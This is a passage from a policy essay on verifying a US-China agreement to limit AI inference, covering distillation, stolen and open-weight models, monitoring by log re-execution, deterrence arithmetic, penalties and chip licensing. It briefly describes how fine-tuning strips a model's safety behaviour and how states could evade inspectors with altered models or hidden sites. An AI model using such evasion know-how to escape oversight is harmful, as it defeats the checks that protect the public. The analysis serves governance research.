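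The new model then has its own fingerprint. A rule that covered models "derived from" an approved one would require proof of the derivation, and most of that proof would be one party's logs about the other party's companies. The copy would also lack the original provider's filters, because those run on the provider's servers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation can also strip out guardrails, although the ones he mentioned are meant to keep answers politically neutral and truthful (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

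So far, threats have had little visible effect. After the White House promised in April to fight distillation, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the plan would worry Chinese labs. The September advisory fits that view, since it alleges that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

A state could also steal a model's parameters, which would give it an exact copy without training anything. CNN cites Google's threat researchers as saying that hackers increasingly target proprietary models and source code. Inspectors would recognise the copy's fingerprint if it appeared at a declared site, so the state would have reason to retrain it slightly or run it elsewhere.

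### What open-weight release does to an agreement

Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal or distil it, and after publication neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. When someone runs the model on their own machine, no provider can log its use or suspend their account. Ansari concludes that governments can then apply controls only to the chips.

Users can also change such a model. Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can disable a model's safety behaviour, which explains the low ratings against a state fine-tuner. The state can remove refusals that the developer trained into the parameters, and a separate filter on a company's server works only if people use the model through that server. The one adequate rating, for reports of capability evaluations, assumes that someone tests the altered model. Ansari concedes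 that a capable adversary could decline to run the test or substitute another model.

Open models are already widely used. Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, with 153.6 million of those in February (Technically). Some open models are capable enough to matter for security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which Z.AI's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not reached users.

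How much an agreement could achieve by restricting closed models depends on how soon open ones catch up. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on a general index of ability, put the leading open models an average of three months behind the most capable models, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The group's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

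The estimates vary because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for public questions. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months. For an agreement about dangerous abilities, the cyber figure is more useful than an overall score. If two states restricted a new closed model on 1 January because it was too good at hacking, they could expect a comparable open model in July or early August.

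A size threshold for models would not catch all of these. According to Ansari, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. Matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take about 10^24 two years later, so the sample rule would cover the original model but not an open equivalent.

Supporters of open release argue that open models are cheap and easy to adapt, and that their users don't depend on a foreign company that might cut them off. They add that researchers can examine the models without asking permission, and that defenders benefit as well as attackers. Hugging Face found this in July, when the safeguards on American models blocked its requests and a Chinese open model helped. Ansari also cites Gomes's argument that restricting open models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

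Opponents reply that release is irreversible, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month later can do nothing about it. The Firefox result supports them, because attackers could use such a model before ordinary users had installed the fix. The argument that defenders benefit too is strongest where they can act as quickly as attackers. A software company with good engineers often can, but a hospital with old computers seldom can. The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, because a defence may take years to develop.

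Open models do have one advantage for an agreement, which is that inspectors can re-run their recorded computations without asking anyone to reveal secret parameters. This removes a major obstacle to re-execution. States could also quite easily verify a ban on releasing untested models, because releases are public. The ban would have to apply before release, and it would not bind developers in countries outside the agreement. It would also restrict China more than the United States, because leading Chinese companies publish many of their best models and leading American companies mostly do not, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

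### The same tests applied to the United States and its allies

To the Chinese government, the United States looks like the state-level deployer in Ansari's ratings. It hosts about half of the world's computing capacity, and its government has shown that it can tell OpenAI and Anthropic who may see their models. All four vendors in Ansari's survey are American, so a Chinese inspector would have about as little reason to trust their logs as an American inspector would have to trust logs from a Chinese ministry.

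China has similar reasons to distrust American chips. Nvidia's location software helps the company find smuggled hardware, but it also lets an American company see where its customers' chips are. A verification device meant to report to both governments might have a hidden function that sends data to only one of them. The United States would suspect the same of a device with Huawei parts, so it has less reason than most states to dismiss China's concern.

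Inspectors are no easier to trust. The NSA, which helped write the accusation about distillation, also breaks into foreign computers. In January 1999, American officials told *The New York Times* that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. Replacing Americans with British, Canadian or Australian inspectors would not help much, because those countries share intelligence with Washington. China would probably insist on its own inspectors, or on a team from countries that neither side could easily direct.

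The United States can use Chinese models more easily than China can use American ones. An American agency can often download a leading Chinese model and run it at home, so it needs no reseller and leaves no trace in a Chinese company's logs.

Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material they trained on. These cases differ in scale from the Chinese ones, and nobody has shown that they involved thousands of false accounts. But a rule against training on another company's outputs without permission would have to cover xAI as well as DeepSeek, so the United States would have to specify if it wanted to ban only the use of false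 accounts.

The agencies advise providers to move suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them (Help Net Security), which would cause trouble under an agreement. If the provider's log still named the better model, re-execution would show that the record was false, just as it would for a state hiding a forbidden model. The provider could log the change honestly, but Chinese inspectors who sampled the log might learn which accounts it had caught. Secret changes would also make outside tests unreliable. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers about such changes, but a Chinese institute testing an American model through an ordinary account might look just like a distiller.

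The two sides could reduce their distrust of equipment by building it together. Baker and colleagues recommend devices that both have vetted, and chip security features with published designs. A published design is only useful if the finished chip matches it. To check, each side could take chips at random from a delivery, scan their layers and compare the layout with the design. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved research problem.

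## What would make states comply

Even monitoring equipment that both sides trusted could only reveal a violation, not prevent it. Whether a government keeps its promise depends on what it expects to gain by breaking it and to lose if the other side finds out. Under the sample rule on tested models, a government would have to hold back useful models until they passed and let foreigners examine its data centres. It would be even worse off if it held back alone, because its rival could secretly use a better model to spy on it or outfight it.

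Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an example in which two states agree to pause the development of more capable models, and each can secretly continue. Gan chose the values for illustration. Higher numbers are better for the state making the choice:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| State continues | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The state does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If both governments reason this way, each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each could have had 2.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a limit on inference creates the same temptation. Harack and colleagues conclude that states need both verification and enforcement to escape it.

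A few treaties operate without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Governments that expect AI to decide wars will probably worry more about secret violations of AI controls.

### When cheating stops paying

Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects, S what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the chance that they do. Compared with complying, cheating is worth on average:

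(1 − p) × G − p × S

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when:

p > G ÷ (G + S)

Suppose a secret violation would be worth $2 billion to a government and the penalty would cost it $8 billion. The government would expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection were above 20% (2 ÷ 10). If the same violation could bring a lasting military lead that the government valued at $72 billion, the chance would have to be above 90% to deter it (72 ÷ 80). In Gan's example, a state that cheats gains 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) if undetected and loses 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0) if detected, because its rival resumes its own programme. The threshold is about 32%.

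The formula also gives the penalty needed to deter a violation when the chance of detection is known. A monthly sample of 3,200 records had a 3% chance of exposing an operator that used a forbidden model for only ten long hacking attempts, so the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the gain. If the operator made 1,000 attempts, the chance of exposure would rise to 96%, and a penalty of about 4% of the gain would be enough. Small violations are therefore hard to deter unless their gains are also small, and ten successful attacks on the right targets might be worth a great deal.

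### Speed and a decisive lead

The formula does not account for how long a violation goes undetected. In Gan's model, the weaker state starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a rival that had paused. Because both sides keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, a secret programme that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7.

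Inspectors have to find violations sooner as the pause goes on, which makes monitoring more expensive. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either state gains from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up sooner, in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

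An inference violation can be over much sooner, because the model already exists. In the earlier example, 5,000 chips could run about 43,000 long hacking attempts in two days. If inspectors discovered this a month later, the other states could still penalize the violator, but they couldn't undo the attacks.

A state with a decisive lead may also be too strong to punish, in which case S falls as G rises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enforcement would have to be very strong where such a lead is possible, and might have to respond to fairly small deviations.

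Deterrence is also weaker than prevention. At Gan's 32% threshold, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either state gains by cooperating.

The penalty must also be one that the other side would really impose. In Gan's example, a state that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 from resuming its own programme and 0.6 from waiting, so its threat is believable. In Gan's AI scenario, an immediate race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than join it. Its rival knows this, so even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter the rival from cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

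None of these dates is a forecast. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the risk that a rival's inspectors will learn military secrets inside a data centre. A government could reject an agreement because of that risk even if the monitoring were free.

### What states could offer

A reward strengthens deterrence only if the giver can stop it when the other side cheats. Harack and colleagues list many things that states could transfer or pool, and these differ a good deal in how easily the giver could withdraw them:

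| Offer | What the receiving state gets | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power on its own territory | Future deliveries only |
| Rented computing power | Use of chips in another country | Yes, within hours |
| Access to a model over a network | Answers, but not the model's parameters | Yes, unless resellers get round the block |
| A model's parameters | A copy to run and adapt | No |
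| Shared defences | Warnings and fixes for software flaws | Future help only |

Rented computing power looks like the best reward for an agreement on inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The November chip rule now threatens that supply. The United States could offer a Chinese company a licence to rent, for example, 5,000 H100s in Malaysia if inspectors could check which models ran on them. The chips would stay outside China, and the United States could end the licence if the checks failed.

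Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, the United States could replace export bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. Belfield proposes a treaty based on this exchange of oversight for access to chips, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified AI rules could import the most advanced chips.

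States could also pool money and engineers to build AI for defence, such as systems that find and repair software flaws. Harack and colleagues think pooled projects can be verified today, because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions. Shared safety research could make an agreement last longer. In Gan's model, if the weaker state matches the leader's safety research, the risk during a 36-month pause falls by about a third, and the agreement can last until month 25 instead of month 19.

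So far the United States has traded chips mostly for things other than control over their use. In December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell advanced chips to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, as FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports. The rules that followed in January did include promises about use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the exporter had to certify that the chips would not be used for military or intelligence purposes, and that users in China would screen their customers and keep the chips physically secure. But the exporter's certification doesn't let anyone see what the chips are doing.

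The buyers were not very eager either. Nvidia had sold no H200s under the new policy by the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Semafor's *Nvidia’s Huang a ‘bargaining chip’ in China*. Beijing later let a few companies buy limited numbers. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

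At the Geneva talks in 2024, China tied progress on AI safety to the lifting of chip controls, according to former American officials. By September 2026 the US trade representative was saying that controls based on national security were "off the table", and the two sides did not discuss them in their AI talks. Leaving the controls out made the talks easier, but it also removed the largest concession Washington could have offered in return for inspections.

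### What states could withhold

A threat works only if it adds to what a state is already suffering. Suppose losing access to American technology would cost China $8 billion, but the United States already imposes $6 billion of that for other reasons. China would then risk only the remaining $2 billion by violating the controls. For a violation worth $2 billion if undetected, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 20% to 50%.

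The United States could restore the threat by easing some controls under an agreement and promising to reimpose them after a violation. It would have to deliver the chips in instalments, since a buyer that had received three years' supply at once would have much less to lose. China would also need some assurance that the next American administration would keep the bargain while China complied.

China has recently shown how a suspended penalty can work. In December 2024 it responded to American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. It suspended the ban during the 2025 trade truce, and extended the suspension on 24 November 2026, after the new American rule on rented chips. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping a "re-escalation switch". The threat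 is serious because China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and making it costs China little while the ban is suspended.

A ban on mineral exports would be an awkward penalty for violating an AI agreement, because Beijing already threatens to use it in disputes over tariffs and chips. If Beijing imposed the ban over one of those disputes, it would have less leverage left to punish secret inference.

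### Acting on doubtful findings

Inspectors will seldom catch a state in the act. They are more likely to find a gap in the accounts or a record that does not match. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating in a given month. A check catches a cheat 30% of the time and wrongly flags an honest state 1% of the time. The chance that an alarm is right is then:

0.05 × 0.30 ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 61%

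That is too low to justify a severe penalty. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the figure rises to 98%. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for gathering better evidence after the first alarm, and Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly forceful steps.

If the monthly accounts of a site with 10,000 H100s left the work of 2,000 chips unexplained, the inspectors would first ask why, and the operator might answer that demand had been low. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides for such questions, so that foreign ministers don't have to handle minor technical faults.

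If the answer did not convince the inspectors, they would concentrate on that site. They could interview more of its staff, or re-run 32,000 records instead of 3,200. This extra scrutiny gives honest operators a reason to keep good records. The next step could be to ask the state to accept checks that the agreement normally rules out. Some of the operator's own employees might read the suspicious records first, and the inspectors might eventually read the code, which would reveal some of the operator's secrets.

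In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 an hour for each H100, a week's pause at this site would waste about $3.4 million of computing time, and the customers might lose much more. A pause would also not stop chips at a hidden site from running.

Baker and colleagues add that the other states could impose part of a penalty when the evidence is incomplete, for instance by delaying half of the next delivery of chips. Otherwise a government could commit many small violations that add up to a large one, each too doubtful to punish. Refusing to cooperate with an investigation could itself count as a violation, so that a government would gain nothing by keeping investigators out.

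Partial penalties will sometimes fall on innocent states, which is unfair and also weakens deterrence. Suppose a violation is worth $2 billion to a government, the penalty is $8 billion, and inspectors catch 30% of violations. Cheating then costs the government $0.4 billion on average, because the expected penalty is $2.4 billion and the gain is $2 billion. But if other states wrongly punish honest governments 15% of the time, complying costs $1.2 billion on average, so the government would do better to cheat.

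Some false accusations would also be deliberate. A government might make one to read a rival's code or interrupt a competitor's service. The agreement could limit how many intrusive inspections each side may demand in a year, and require the accuser to show its evidence to the expert commission first. That requirement would be hard to meet when the evidence came from a spy.

### Who may shut down another state's chips

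Koopmanschap and Barten would have operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, with continuous checks that the chips stay off. As a last resort, operators would close the whole site. Shutdown is physically very reliable because an operator can cut the power to a large site from a single point. But enforcement becomes more expensive as thresholds fall and more operators become able to break the rules.

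A shutdown is the most politically dangerous step. The same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an air force, and a government that lost it during a crisis might think an attack was coming. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the hardware.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one way to make states comply. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would let the chip run only with a current, signed licence. Any one of several major states could issue the licence, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. This would prevent a single hostile government from shutting off another country's chips. But each of these major states could always license its own chips, however badly it had behaved.

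If chips needed every member's signature to keep running, any member could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Requiring only one signature would let each member block a shutdown of its own chips. A larger group could choose a rule in between, such as four signatures out of seven, but the United States and China could not do so alone. They would need other countries in the group, and would probably argue over which ones.

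The licences would be more useful for chips that go missing. A government might claim to have lost 2,000 chips that it had moved to a secret site. If all the licensing states, including that government, then refused to license those chips, nobody could use them. A government that had really lost them would have little reason to object.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the processor could always allow certain work, such as running models that inspectors have already found safe. A hospital could then keep using its approved model during a dispute.

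States could leave out the switch and rely on verification, and each side could withdraw if the other cheated. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable. The state that was cheated could respond at once, without first removing restrictions from its own chips, so the cheater would gain less of a head start. A hidden flaw in the processors could also free one state from the restrictions while the others remained bound. For a first agreement between the United States and China, withdrawing licences for rented chips seems a safer penalty than a remote switch inside each other's data centres.

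### Agreement, coalition or resilience

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that under a verified agreement, both countries could take time to make their systems safe, instead of taking risks for fear that the other would cut corners and race ahead. The two sides wouldn't have to like each other to comply. Aarne and Petrie calculate that even a 10% perceived chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in an agreement. They assume that each values winning the race at no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that cheating first gives at most a 75% chance of winning.

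Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead. Washington would find it hard to accept an agreement that let China catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspections wouldn't resolve this conflict. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe their proposal would work technically if states adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist. A narrow rule on inference at large sites would disturb the balance of power less than a general halt, so it has a better chance of success.

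Supporters of a leading coalition would rather use the American advantage than bargain it away. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China still depends on foreign chipmaking equipment and cloud computing, and that Washington has not fully used this dependence. Scher and Thiergart, who favour preparing for an agreement, accept that one may be unnecessary in the short term if export controls and very strong security around models preserve the American lead. Belfield proposes that allies develop advanced AI together and seek agreements with adversaries afterwards.

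A coalition can act without China's consent, and its members already share intelligence. But its lead matters less for inference than for training, because China can run models at home and open models soon catch up with closed ones. Tighter controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which slowly reduces the coalition's influence. The strategy may gain time, but the coalition would still need a plan for when its lead shrinks.

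National resilience means preparing for dangerous uses of AI wherever they come from. A government could pay for faster software repairs, back up essential services and stockpile medical supplies without inspecting anyone or revealing its own secrets. These measures would also help against criminals, states outside any agreement, and models running on a few servers that no inspector would find. This is the strongest of the three approaches for small-scale inference.

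Resilience offers less protection where attackers can move faster than defenders, as in the debate over open models. Repairing computers also doesn't stop a rival from using AI to plan a war. But resilience can make an agreement easier to enforce by reducing what a state gains from cheating. If better defences halved the value of the $2 billion violation and the penalty stayed at $8 billion, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 20% to about 11%.
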